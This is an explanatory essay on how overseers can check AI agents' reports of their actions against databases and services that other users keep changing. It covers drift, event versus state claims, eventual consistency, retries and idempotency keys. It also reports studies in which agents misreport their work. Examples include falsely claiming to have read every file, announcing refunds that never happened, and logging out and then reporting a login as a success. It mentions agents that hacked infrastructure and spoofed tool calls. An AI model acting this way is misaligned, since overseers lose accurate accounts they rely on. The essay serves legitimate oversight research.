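# Checking an AI agent's claims against systems that keep changing after it acts

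## An agent's report and the check that comes after it

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other systems by calling tools. People use agents to edit code, update customer records, issue refunds and change prices. They mostly don't watch the agent work, but read its report of what it did afterwards. An overseer, who may be a person or another program, then has to decide whether the report is true. The obvious way to check is to look at the system the agent was told to change.

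Checking an agent's report by looking at the system works well when nobody else changes it. But most systems worth handing to an agent have other users, such as colleagues, customers, scheduled programs and other agents. One of them may have changed the same record by the time the overseer looks, so what she finds may not show whether the agent's report was true.

### The vocabulary

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and the surrounding software carries out, such as a request to set an item's price. The tool's response is whatever comes back, such as "OK", an error message or the contents of a file. The transcript is the record of the whole session. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results in the transcript. The report is the agent's own statement of what it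 did and what resulted, and it is usually the last message in the transcript.

An agent's environment is the set of systems it can read or change. The state is everything that is true of the environment at one moment. A postcondition is a yes-or-no condition that the state should meet if the action worked, such as "item 118 costs 40". The overseer tests a postcondition with a verification query, which is a read-only request to the environment. Many databases also give each record a version number that rises by one at every write, whoever makes it.

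The action time is when the agent acted, and the check time is when the environment responded to the overseer's query. Drift is any change in the environment between these two times that the agent did not cause.

### A price that reads 45

Item 118 in an online shop costs 50. The manager tells an agent to set the price to 40, and the agent reports "done at 14:03". At 17:00 the overseer queries the price and gets 45.

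The number is neither the old price nor the one the manager wanted, so the postcondition fails. But the agent may not have failed, because at least four different sequences of events could have led to this price.

| What happened | Item 118 just after 14:03 | Item 118 at 17:00 | Was the report true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote 40, and a colleague wrote 45 at 15:10 | 40 | 45 | Yes |
| The agent wrote nothing, and the colleague wrote 45 at 15:10 | 50 | 45 | No |
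| The agent wrote 45 by mistake, and nobody else touched the item | 45 | 45 | No |
| The agent changed item 181 instead, and the colleague wrote 45 on item 118 at 15:10 | 50 | 45 | No |

The 17:00 column is the same in every row, so the overseer's query can't show which of these histories happened, and repeating it at 17:01 won't help. The query does rule out two other histories. If the agent had written 40 and everyone had then left the item alone, she would have seen 40, and if nobody had written anything, she would have seen 50. To choose among the remaining four, she has to rely on what she knew before she looked. If colleagues reprice item 118 most afternoons, the first history is quite ordinary. If nobody has changed it in a year, the typing mistake becomes more likely, since it is the only one of the four that doesn't involve a colleague.

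It matters which history is true, because they call for different responses. In the first, the agent did its job, and the manager should talk to the colleague. In the second and third, somebody needs to find out why the agent skipped the write or got the number wrong. In the fourth, item 181 is now on sale at 40, and no query about item 118 will reveal it. An overseer who resets item 118 to 40 without finding out which history is true will satisfy the postcondition, but may overrule a colleague who had a good reason for the change or leave item 181 at the wrong price.

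A version number would have helped the overseer separate the true report from the three false ones in the table. Suppose she had noted that the record was at version 7 before the agent started. At 17:00 it would be at version 9 in the first history, after two writes, and at version 8 in the other three. But she still couldn't tell who made the writes, because a colleague who typed 54, noticed the mistake, and corrected it to 45 would also leave the record at version 9.

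*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions that developers recorded while working with coding agents, and some of its cases closely resemble item 118. In one, which matches the wrong-item history, an agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was meant to update (a proposed change awaiting approval) followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. Another agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version, which was still live. A third reported that its fix was "already on that PR", when the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. All three agents had done real work, which helps make such reports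 convincing.

### Why the report can't settle it

The report in the example is "done at 14:03" in all four histories, so, like the query, it can't show which one occurred. Even a completely honest agent writing at 14:03 can't report what happens at 15:10, and there are good reasons not to assume that reports are completely honest.

The model composes its own report, while the surrounding software records the tool calls as they go out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the two across 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. Reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is expected, since a summary shouldn't list every file the agent opened. But the share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a thin report doesn't warn the reader of a problem. They also compared reports with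 the plans that agents had stated beforehand. The further a session departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work. This is a problem for overseers, who most need an account of what happened when a session goes off course.

The most direct measurement of false reports comes from OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve agents, built on models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6, five file-review jobs: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a release check on a payments service, a vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a sprint plan drawn from 519 documents. Nothing was broken or missing, and for the proprietary models the researchers confirmed that each job's files fitted within the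 model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. Each agent did each job twenty times, except that one model refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file, then searched the transcript for them. A file counted as touched if even one of those lines appeared in a tool's response. This rule is generous, because an agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing a single line of it. Only runs that left files untouched went to another language model, which received the agent's final report and the list of untouched files. It decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. When the researchers repeated each of these judgements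 eight times, all eight agreed in 91.1% of the runs.

In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report (52.8% falsely claimed full coverage and 27.5% didn't mention the gap). One agent opened a single proof out of 240 and reported that it had read them all. Another truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the model its contents. Some agents did report honestly. In one run of the proof review, the agent stated that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the unread group as the main gap.

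Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also did worse work. They missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file.

These rates shouldn't be carried over to agents in general, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately built long, tedious jobs after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in only around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. Both studies drew on the same public collection of sessions, so much of the gap probably arises because Zhang counted only severe cases, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim. This suggests that gross deception is uncommon in everyday work but smaller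 untruths are not. An overseer can't tell from the wording of "done at 14:03" whether the report contains either.

### Attempts and effects

OverclaimBench could rely on transcripts because it measured whether agents had read files. An agent reads a file by receiving its text in a tool's response, which the transcript records. Nothing that happens afterwards can change whether the agent read the file.

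A price, however, can't be fully checked from the transcript. The overseer of item 118 can see whether the agent made a call, for which item, and with what number, which is enough to tell the four histories in the table apart. But in a fifth history, the agent sent the right call for item 118, the tool responded "OK", the write never reached the database, and at 15:10 the colleague changed 50 to 45. That transcript is identical to the one from the afternoon when everything worked, because it records only what the agent attempted and what the tool sent back. Any effect is in the environment, and so is the colleague's write, which doesn't appear in the agent's transcript in any of the histories.

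Anthropic uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between an agent's report and the outcome. The agent may close with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked at how often the report and the outcome differ in simulated customer service, where a program compares the final database with the one the task called for. In a little under half of the failed airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by announcing success, for example by telling a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it.

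Advani then asked five language models to spot these cases from the transcripts. He scored them by the chance that a model rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. The models tended to treat confident closing language as a sign that the work was complete.

Those judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models are much better at reading transcripts. With GPT-6 Astra, Yang and colleagues built a detector that caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But they scored it against what the session's records could support. They also examined 395 claims that agents had taken back after developers challenged them, and had to leave 56 unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work in question and nobody can rebuild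 the original environment from a transcript. A better model could not resolve those claims from the same records.

It also matters who keeps the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the infrastructure of the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. This is one argument for receipts, which are signed records of a call, produced by someone other than the agent's model. Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose signing the logs of agent sessions in *Agentic process evidence*, but they state that a valid signature proves only who produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, not that its contents are true.

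### Three questions

The overseer at 17:00 is really facing three questions, and she will do better if she takes them one at a time.

A trustworthy transcript shows whether the agent acted. For item 118, it shows whether the agent sent a call to set that item to 40.

Only evidence from the environment can show whether the act took effect, that is, whether the price became 40 at any point. An act can fail to take effect even when the agent acted in good faith. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The new default was in place, but the search page still sent its own limit of 100 with every request, so the user would have seen no more results than before.

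Of the three questions, the 17:00 query directly settles only whether the effect still holds. It doesn't, since the query shows a price of 45. An overseer who treats that result as an answer to the first question will sometimes blame an agent that did exactly what the manager asked. If the query had shown 40, the overseer could have made the opposite mistake and credited the agent for a price that a colleague had typed in.

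## What different claims say about time

The agent's "done at 14:03" could mean that it wrote the new price, that the price was 40 when it stopped working, or that the price is 40 for anyone who looks. The overseer needs to know which one is meant before she can check the claim, because a price of 45 at 17:00 refutes only the last. The table lists six claims the agent could make about its work on item 118, with some later observations that bear on each. In the last row, the shop's checkout page was failing before the agent changed the price and works now. A "complete log" has nothing missing.

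| Claim | Confirms it | Refutes it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: "I wrote 40 at 14:03" | A database log that contains the agent's write | A complete log without that write | The price at 17:00 |
| State at a moment: "The price was 40 when I finished" | A reading of 40 from that moment | A reading of any other price from that moment | The price at 17:00 |
| Lasting state: "The price is now 40" | A price of 40 and the same version number as just after the write | Any later reading other than 40 | A log entry for the agent's write |
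| Exact count: "I sent one message about the new price" | A complete log with one message | Two messages in the log, or none in a complete log | One copy in a customer's inbox |
| Absence: "I changed nothing else" | A complete log of the agent's writes, with only item 118 in it | One write by the agent to anything else | The right price on item 118 |
| Cause: "My change fixed the checkout page" | The fault returns when someone undoes the change, and goes when someone restores it | The fault cleared before the change, or carried on after it | A working checkout page at 17:00 |

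### Events and states

The event claim is that the agent set the price of item 118 to 40 at 14:03, and the claim about a moment is that the price was 40 at 14:03. Neither implies the other. If a colleague had already set the price to 40 at noon, the agent could have written nothing and the price would still have been 40 at 14:03. If a scheduled program replaced the agent's 40 with another price before the agent finished, the event happened but the price was no longer 40 by the end.

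Agents often treat an event as proof of a state. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers altered how websites behaved while agents used them. An agent running Gemini-3.1-Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a success response that the researchers had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. Four of the six text-based agents declared completion in 99–100% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed.

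A missing log entry disproves an event claim only if the log is complete. In OverclaimBench, an agent could hand part of its reading to subagents, which are other model sessions that it starts and instructs. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 61 of 100 runs. Smyth and colleagues therefore gathered the subagents' records before counting any file as unread. Without those records, an agent that had delegated its reading could have looked like one that had skipped it.

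The word "now" in "the price is now 40" is ambiguous. An overseer who reads the claim at 17:00 may well take it to mean that price(t) = 40 for every t from 14:03 to 17:00. A single reading of 45 during that period refutes this, but a single reading of 40 doesn't confirm it, because the price could have gone to 45 and come back. An unchanged version number rules that out. If she only cares about the price at 17:00, one reading at that time is enough.

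### Counts and absences

The count claim is that the agent sent exactly one message about the new price during its session, which means it sent at least one and at most one. A copy in a customer's inbox proves the first part but not the second, because the agent may have sent another message when the first call timed out, and the customer may have deleted one of the two. "At most one" is a claim of absence, which is harder to confirm.

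"I changed nothing else" means that the agent wrote to no record other than item 118 between the start of its session and 14:03. Computer scientists call this a safety property, meaning that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) point out in *Defining Liveness* that if the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can remedy it. So a single write to another record permanently refutes the agent's claim, even if the agent reversed it a second later. To confirm the claim, the overseer has to account for every record over the whole session.

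An overseer can look for stray changes by comparing the whole state before and after the agent's work. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores agents this way and gives no weight to the agent's own account. The comparison covers data, access rights, settings and metadata such as how long the database retains its records. Before the experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged each database to make sure the comparison would detect the damage. But the comparison can't show a write that the agent made and then reversed. In a shop with other users, it would also pick up everything colleagues changed in the meantime, and the overseer would have to work out who made each change.

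Many tests don't check for unrequested changes. The automatic checks in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) test only whether the requested state exists at the end, so an agent that also created a second record would pass. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers reviewed every state-changing request in 5,825 runs. On information-only tasks, where any write was unrequested, they found writes in 9 of 465 tasks for one agent and 2 of 466 for another. That's rare, but the agents had no reason to write anything in those tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a stricter check that compares the final database with the expected one in each of 507 cases. This catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

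An agent's claim that it changed nothing else is weak evidence even when the agent is honest, because it may not know what its own calls did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a tool call does to the file system. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

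### Causes

The claim "My change fixed the checkout page" has three parts: the fault was present before the change, it was absent afterwards, and it would have continued if the agent had not made the change. A log can establish the first two but not the third, which concerns a history that never happened. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) defines this kind of causal claim exactly. One condition causes another if both hold in the actual history and the second fails in all the most similar histories in which the first fails. The cause must also be minimal, so it includes nothing the effect didn't need.

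The overseer can't observe those other histories, but she can try to approximate one by undoing the change to see whether the fault returns, then restoring it to see whether the fault goes away. Each time this pattern repeats, coincidence becomes less likely. This works for a price or a setting, but not for a one-time repair such as restarting a stuck program, because there is nothing to undo.

Two tests of agents that repair failing online services check different things. *SREGym* (2026) checks the system's state, meaning whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), the testing program introduces faults into a running service and later reverts them itself, so the service may recover without the agent's help. The researchers therefore credit only repairs that the agent completed before the program reverted the fault. This rules out the program's revert as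 the cause of the recovery, but other possible causes can remain when several faults are active at once. Across the three applications in the test, between 39% and 76% of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault.

### Conditions on a state and on a history

Reading the whole state at one moment is enough to evaluate a state condition, such as "item 118 costs 40". A history condition, such as "the agent wrote 40 before the colleague wrote 45", depends on the sequence of states and the events between them. By 17:00, all six claims in the table have become history conditions, although the claim about the lasting state includes one state condition, that the price is 40 at 17:00.

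A check that reads only the final state can't always settle a history condition. Two histories can end in exactly the same state even though the condition is true of one and false of the other. The check then has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. For example, if the shop's database stores only prices, "the agent wrote 40 and the colleague wrote 45" and "the agent wrote nothing and the colleague wrote 45" end in the same state. If the database also stores version numbers, the final state keeps a trace of the agent's write, because the extra write leaves a higher number.

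*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives a small example of a system whose state doesn't preserve all its past inputs. A server receives whole numbers and reports whether each is the largest or smallest so far, so it needs to store only the current minimum and maximum. After 2, 5 and 9 it stores 2 and 9, and after 2, 7 and 9 it stores the same, so nobody can recover the middle number. Lamport and Merz add what they call a history variable, which records past inputs without affecting anything else the server does. With a suitable history variable, even a claim that one kind of action happened before another can be stated as a condition on a single state.

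Lamport and Merz use history variables in proofs about a system, so nobody has to build them into the running software. An overseer needs a real one, such as a version number or a column with the time of the last write. It helps only with the questions it was designed for. The history variable in the example is a set, which ignores repetition, so it is the same after 2, 5, 5 and 9 as after 2, 5 and 9. It could show that the server had received a 5 but not how many times.

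*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies history conditions directly to agents' tool calls. It begins with two runs in which an agent gives the same answer to a question about some code. In one run the agent searches the code and reads a file first, and in the other it looks nothing up. A check of the answer alone would pass both. With AgentLTL, an overseer can write rules such as "a search must come before the answer", and the software can block a call that would break one. But while an agent is still running, nobody can establish that it has broken the rule "close every file you open", because it may still close the file. By contrast, a single event can refute an absence claim at any point.

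Agents quite often do something wrong on the way to the correct final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined simulated customer-service runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 that a benchmark had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of those successes included a violation, such as ignoring a company rule or giving the customer false information. GPT-5 did most of the judging, so the exact shares depend on its accuracy. A check of the final database can't detect a false statement to a customer unless the statement leaves some trace there.

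### Conditions that stay true

Some conditions, once true, stay true whatever other people do next. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport describe a way to record the state of a system spread over many machines, partly to detect such conditions, which they call stable properties. A property is stable if, whenever it is true in one state, it is also true in every state the system can reach from there. One of their examples is "The computation has terminated." "Item 118 costs 40" isn't stable, because a colleague can change the price to 45. It would become stable if the shop locked the price permanently, so whether a condition is stable depends on what the environment allows.

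For a stable property, a "no" can show more about the past than a "yes". Suppose a mail server keeps a permanent list of sent messages, without times, and the agent reported at 14:03 that it had sent one. If the message isn't on the list at 17:00, it wasn't there at 14:03, because messages never leave the list, so the report is false. If the message is on the list, it will stay there, but the agent may have sent it after the report, at 15:10 for example. For an unstable condition such as a price, a "no" at 17:00 shows nothing by itself about 14:03.

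Statements about the past are the most useful source of stable properties. In tense logic, P stands for "it has at some time been the case that" and G for "it will always be the case that". *Temporal Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the axiom φ → GPφ, which it puts in words as "What is, will always have been". Once the agent has sent an email, "the email was sent" is true at every later time. Recalling the message may remove copies, but it can't undo the sending. "The email is in the inbox" isn't stable, because the recipient can delete it or a filter can move it. An empty inbox at 17:00 therefore doesn't prove that the agent sent nothing.

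Deleted files are more confusing because a new file can take the old one's name. Suppose the agent deletes a file called prices.csv at 14:03, and a scheduled program creates a new prices.csv at 16:00. A query for that name at 17:00 will find a file, but "the file was deleted" is still true. "No file called prices.csv exists" is no longer true, and it was never stable. Chandy and Lamport had the same difficulty with deadlock, in which programs wait for one another indefinitely. "The system is deadlocked" stops being true if someone breaks the deadlock and restarts the work. They solved this by numbering the phases of the computation, because "the kth phase has terminated" stays true whatever starts next. An overseer can similarly look up a file by its unique identifier instead of its name, provided the system never reuses identifiers.

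A claim can be stable even when the evidence for it isn't. Chandy and Lamport define stability for conditions on states, but "the email was sent" is a condition on a history, so the overseer can test it only if the environment keeps a trace. If anyone can empty the sent folder, "the message was sent" is stable but "the message is in the sent folder" isn't. Similarly, drift can make the lasting-state claim about item 118 false. The other five claims concern what had happened by 14:03, so a colleague's action at 15:10 can destroy the evidence for them but can't change whether they are true.

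### An agent that logged itself out

In 2026, a researcher working alone tested agents that operate a web browser. One task was to log in to a practice website. The site shows logged-out visitors a "Login" link and logged-in visitors a "Logout" link, so the test for success was whether the page showed "Logout" after the agent stopped. The researcher set this test before the runs and didn't show it to the agents.

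An agent running Llama-3.3-70B logged in by typing the username and password and clicking "Login". It correctly noted that the "Logout" link indicated a successful login, but then clicked that link, which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. It reported, "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

The agent's report of "a successful login" is true if it refers to an event, and will stay true, because the agent did log in. It is false if it means that the agent was logged in when it finished, which the task required. The agent cited a "Login" link as evidence, but the page shows that link when nobody is logged in, so it contradicts the second reading. It doesn't settle the first, because the page looks the same whether the agent never logged in or logged in and out again, and only the record of the agent's clicks can distinguish those cases.

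This model logged itself out in 34 of 89 runs, and the rate ranged from 10% to 60% between sessions. Mistral Small saw the same page, stopped after logging in, and correctly reported success. The researcher then gave Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b four tasks each, twenty times per task, without interfering. No agent reported failure in any of those 160 runs. Both models passed the login task every time. Across the other three tasks, 91 runs ended in a false report of success, and five ran out of steps before reaching a conclusion.

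Agents sometimes report failure honestly. When the researcher cut the login session partway through the task by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The researcher attributes this to the failure being conspicuous, since the login page came back mid-task. But the "Login" link also came back for the Llama agent, which took it as proof of success, so a visible sign of failure isn't always enough for an agent to recognize it.

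The researcher cautions that twenty runs per combination of task and model can distinguish 0 from 20 but little else, that there were only eight combinations, and that nobody else had repeated the work. All three models are well behind the best current ones. The login failures can no longer be reproduced on the original service, because the company that hosted the Llama model withdrew it partway through the project.

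## Checks made before the effect is visible

The overseer of item 118 looked three hours after the agent acted, and by then a colleague may have changed the price. Looking at 14:04 would have avoided that problem, but the environment might have accepted the agent's write without showing it yet, or might still have been processing it.

Checking too early is more dangerous with a payment than with a price change, because repeating a payment does more damage. Suppose the manager asks the agent to charge a customer 40 for item 118, the payment tool returns an error, and the overseer immediately looks for the charge.

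### How a response and its effect can disagree

The error may be a timeout. The payment service charges the card, but its response gets lost or arrives after the agent's software has stopped waiting, so the agent sees only "timeout". According to the *Status Codes* documentation for gRPC, a system that programs use to call one another, this error can appear even when the operation completed successfully. Stripe, a payments company, likewise instructs developers in *Advanced error handling* to treat the outcome as "indeterminate" when its servers return a 500 error, which signals a general server failure.

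After a request to charge a card times out, a query may confirm the charge if the service has already made it. But the request may still be in a queue, in which case the query finds nothing and the charge goes through a minute later. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) identifies three histories that fit a timeout followed by "not found": the request failed for good, it is still running, or it has finished but the query can't see the result. Sending the charge again is right in the first case, but in the other two the customer pays twice.

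A finished charge can be temporarily invisible because large services keep several copies of their data, and a write reaches some copies before others. Many of these services offer only eventual consistency. Werner Vogels of Amazon defines this as a guarantee that if nobody makes new updates to an object, all reads will eventually return its last updated value (*Eventually Consistent*, All Things Distributed, 2008). The inconsistency window is his term for the period before every observer is certain to see an update.

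Suppose the payment service keeps three copies of its records. At 14:03:00 it records the charge in the first copy. At 14:03:01 the overseer queries the second copy, which doesn't have the charge yet. At 14:03:05 the first copy passes the charge to the other two, and from then on any query will find it. During those five seconds, the charge exists, but whether the overseer finds it depends on which copy the query reaches.

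*Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, explains that a command sent immediately after a virtual machine is created may return a "not found" error even though the machine exists. The same error can follow a command to terminate a machine that is still running. A checker who relies on an early "not found" may therefore reject a true report that a machine was created or accept a false report that one was deleted.

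Partial success causes a different mistake. An agent recording an invoice may create the row but fail to fill in the amount. If the overseer checks only whether the row exists, she will accept unfinished work. If the agent adds only ten of twenty rows, sending all twenty again will duplicate those ten. Her query has to test every part of the intended result.

A service may reject an agent's write because someone else changed the record first. The rejection normally means that the agent's write had no effect, even if the price is now the 40 that the agent tried to set, because a colleague set it. But a service can also reject a repeated request after the first one succeeded. Suppose the agent's first request raises the record from version 7 to version 8, the response gets lost, and the agent's software sends the request again. The service rejects the second request because the agent's first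 request has already moved the record to version 8.

### True, false or unknown

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), a check returns "true" if the postcondition holds, "false" if it doesn't, and "unknown" if the state is inconclusive. "Not found" should count as "unknown" for as long as the effect could still appear. If the only verdicts were "it worked" and "it failed", an overseer would have to count every effect she can't see yet as a failure.

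The usual way to resolve an "unknown" is to poll, which means repeating the query until it succeeds or a deadline passes. AWS recommends starting with a wait of a couple of seconds and increasing it gradually to a few minutes. AWS's ready-made polling command, *instance-exists*, queries every five seconds and stops after 40 failed checks, or a little over three minutes.

When a deadline passes and the effect hasn't appeared, the overseer can change its verdict on the claim from "unknown" to "false" only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Suppose a request sent at time t takes at most Δ to execute, and its effect takes at most λ more to become visible. If a query after t + Δ + λ finds nothing, the request failed, provided nobody has removed the effect in the meantime. Without a guaranteed maximum delay, the deadline only determines when the overseer stops waiting.

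*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no method of querying solves this problem for an agent that must complete an action exactly once and can't mark its requests so that the service recognises repeats. Suppose the first request times out and will never execute. To complete the task within some time T, the agent has to send the request again within T. Now suppose instead that the first request is only slow, and will execute after a delay longer than T + λ. Until it executes, every query returns what it would have returned if the request had failed. The agent therefore sends the request again, and the action happens twice.

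Li also used simulated services to measure how well waiting works. When a timed-out request always executed 90 seconds after the agent sent it, waiting 60 seconds before checking gave exactly one effect in 43% of runs, while waiting 120 seconds gave 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Long waits also give other people more time to change the record.

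The overseer can avoid waiting for every copy of the data to update by querying the copy that first recorded the agent's write. If she can't choose which copy to query, she can check the version number of the reading she gets. If the agent's write produced version 8, for example, a reading at version 7 must come from an out-of-date copy, so she can discard it and try again.

Some systems let the operator prevent stale reads. Vogels gives the condition as W + R > N, where N is the number of copies of the data, W is how many must confirm a write before it counts as complete, and R is how many each read consults. With three copies, W = 2 and R = 2, every read includes at least one copy that has the latest completed write, but with W = 1 and R = 1, a read can miss it.

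None of this reveals a request that is still in a queue, since no copy shows its effect yet. To find one, the overseer needs to check the status of the request itself, not look for the charge it should produce. Liu and colleagues include such a lookup in their simulation. It returns "not executed" only if the original operation has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

### Keys that make a retry safe

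Repeating some actions does no harm. If the agent sets the price of item 118 to 40 twice, the price is still 40. Computer scientists call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it doesn't change the result. Charging a card isn't idempotent, and neither is lowering a price by 10, which takes a price of 50 down to 30 if the agent does it twice.

An idempotency key lets a service recognise a repeated request. The agent's software attaches a unique value to the charge and reuses that value if it has to send the charge again. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft web standard, sets out how the service should respond. If it has already finished the first request, it returns a response consistent with that request and doesn't repeat the action. If the first request is still running, it returns a conflict error, which at least shows that the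 charge is pending. If the key arrives with different contents, such as another amount, the service refuses the request.

A repeated error under the same idempotency key isn't new evidence of failure. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company saves the first response for each key and returns it for every later request with that key, even if it was a 500 error. Five identical errors may be five copies of one response. Stripe keeps keys for only about 24 hours, after which the same key can start a second charge. If the outcome is still unknown by then, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying and investigate.

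In Li's tests, when every write accepted a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% when the network delivered one request twice, a fault that produces no error. None of the 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates for slow requests came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new one for the retry.

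Agents can also pick the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the key from its original request and asked what to do after a timeout. It reused the key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also included an unrelated key, labelled "Candidate recovery key", it reused the original in only 10 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, were right every time, so this weakness is specific to Luna.

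### An experiment on checking before retrying

Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper, software between the model and its tools. When a tool returns an ambiguous error, the wrapper waits, checks the postcondition, and resends the request only if the verdict is "false". Each request carries an idempotency key. They compared this with an agent prompted to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out the keys. Both used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model.

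The agents worked on two tasks in a simulated environment. In one, the agent had to create a customer record, make it active and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark it as recorded. The simulator introduced timeouts, delayed visibility, partial success and conflicts with other writers, with respective probabilities of 5%, 5%, 3% and 2% at the low fault level and 35%, 25%, 15% and 10% at the high level. Each method did each task 25 times at each of three fault levels, for a total of 300 runs.

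| Task | Fault level | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

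The wrapper cut duplicates at every fault level, and on the customer task at high fault it also raised success from 64% to 100%. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but its p-values for the customer task are 0.0502 at low fault and 0.0622 at medium fault, both just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each cell had 25 runs, so one run changes a cell's rate by four percentage points.

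The wrapper could succeed in every customer run while duplicating something in a fifth of them because the formal success condition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages. A run in which the customer received two welcome messages could still count as a success.

A separate experiment on the customer task at medium fault tested which part of the wrapper helped. Blind retry succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking and then retrying in about 72%, and checking without ever retrying in about 80%. Duplicate rates were about 42%, 28% and 20% respectively. Each pair of rates adds up to 100%, so runs with a duplicate apparently counted as failures, and these figures aren't comparable with those in the table. Mansoor and colleagues suggest that each retry creates another chance for a duplicate or a new fault. Never retrying would look worse in a system where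 requests often fail outright, because the work would stay undone.

Some duplicates remained, partly because the check can read an out-of-date copy, return "false" and prompt a needless retry. The key should make that retry harmless, but the wrapper computes it from the agent, the type of action, the contents and a block of time. A retry therefore gets a new key, and can create a duplicate, if it falls into the next block or if the model has reworded the welcome message.

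The wrapper's retries can't fully explain the duplicates, though, because the version that never retried still produced them in about 20% of runs. The model probably made a new call after the wrapper reported failure. The published algorithm seems to make this more likely. Taken literally, with its limit of one retry, it resends the request and then reports failure without reading the second response. It also reports failure if the check ends in "unknown", without indicating to the model that the action may have worked.

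The results come from a simulator with two short tasks and checks that the researchers wrote by hand for each. The blind-retry agent was also told to retry without checking, while stronger models usually check without being told to. When Li put a similar wrapper, without keys, around such models, it barely helped. The share of runs that completed the task with no duplicates fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol, stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5, and rose from 59% to 62% for the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

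### Acting on an early "not found"

Li's tests show that the value of checking before a retry depends heavily on whether the effect is visible yet. When the service had carried out a request and only the response was missing, the six strongest models created duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models created duplicates in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing, and sent the request again.

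All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a slow request still created a duplicate. Almost all of them were using services whose documentation states how long a write takes to become visible, and they waited that long after the error. But that delay starts when the request executes, and the request had not yet executed when the error occurred.

The strongest models created duplicates in 13% of runs when the service offered no query, compared with 28% when they could query an up-to-date copy and 31% when the copy lagged. Without a query, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened.

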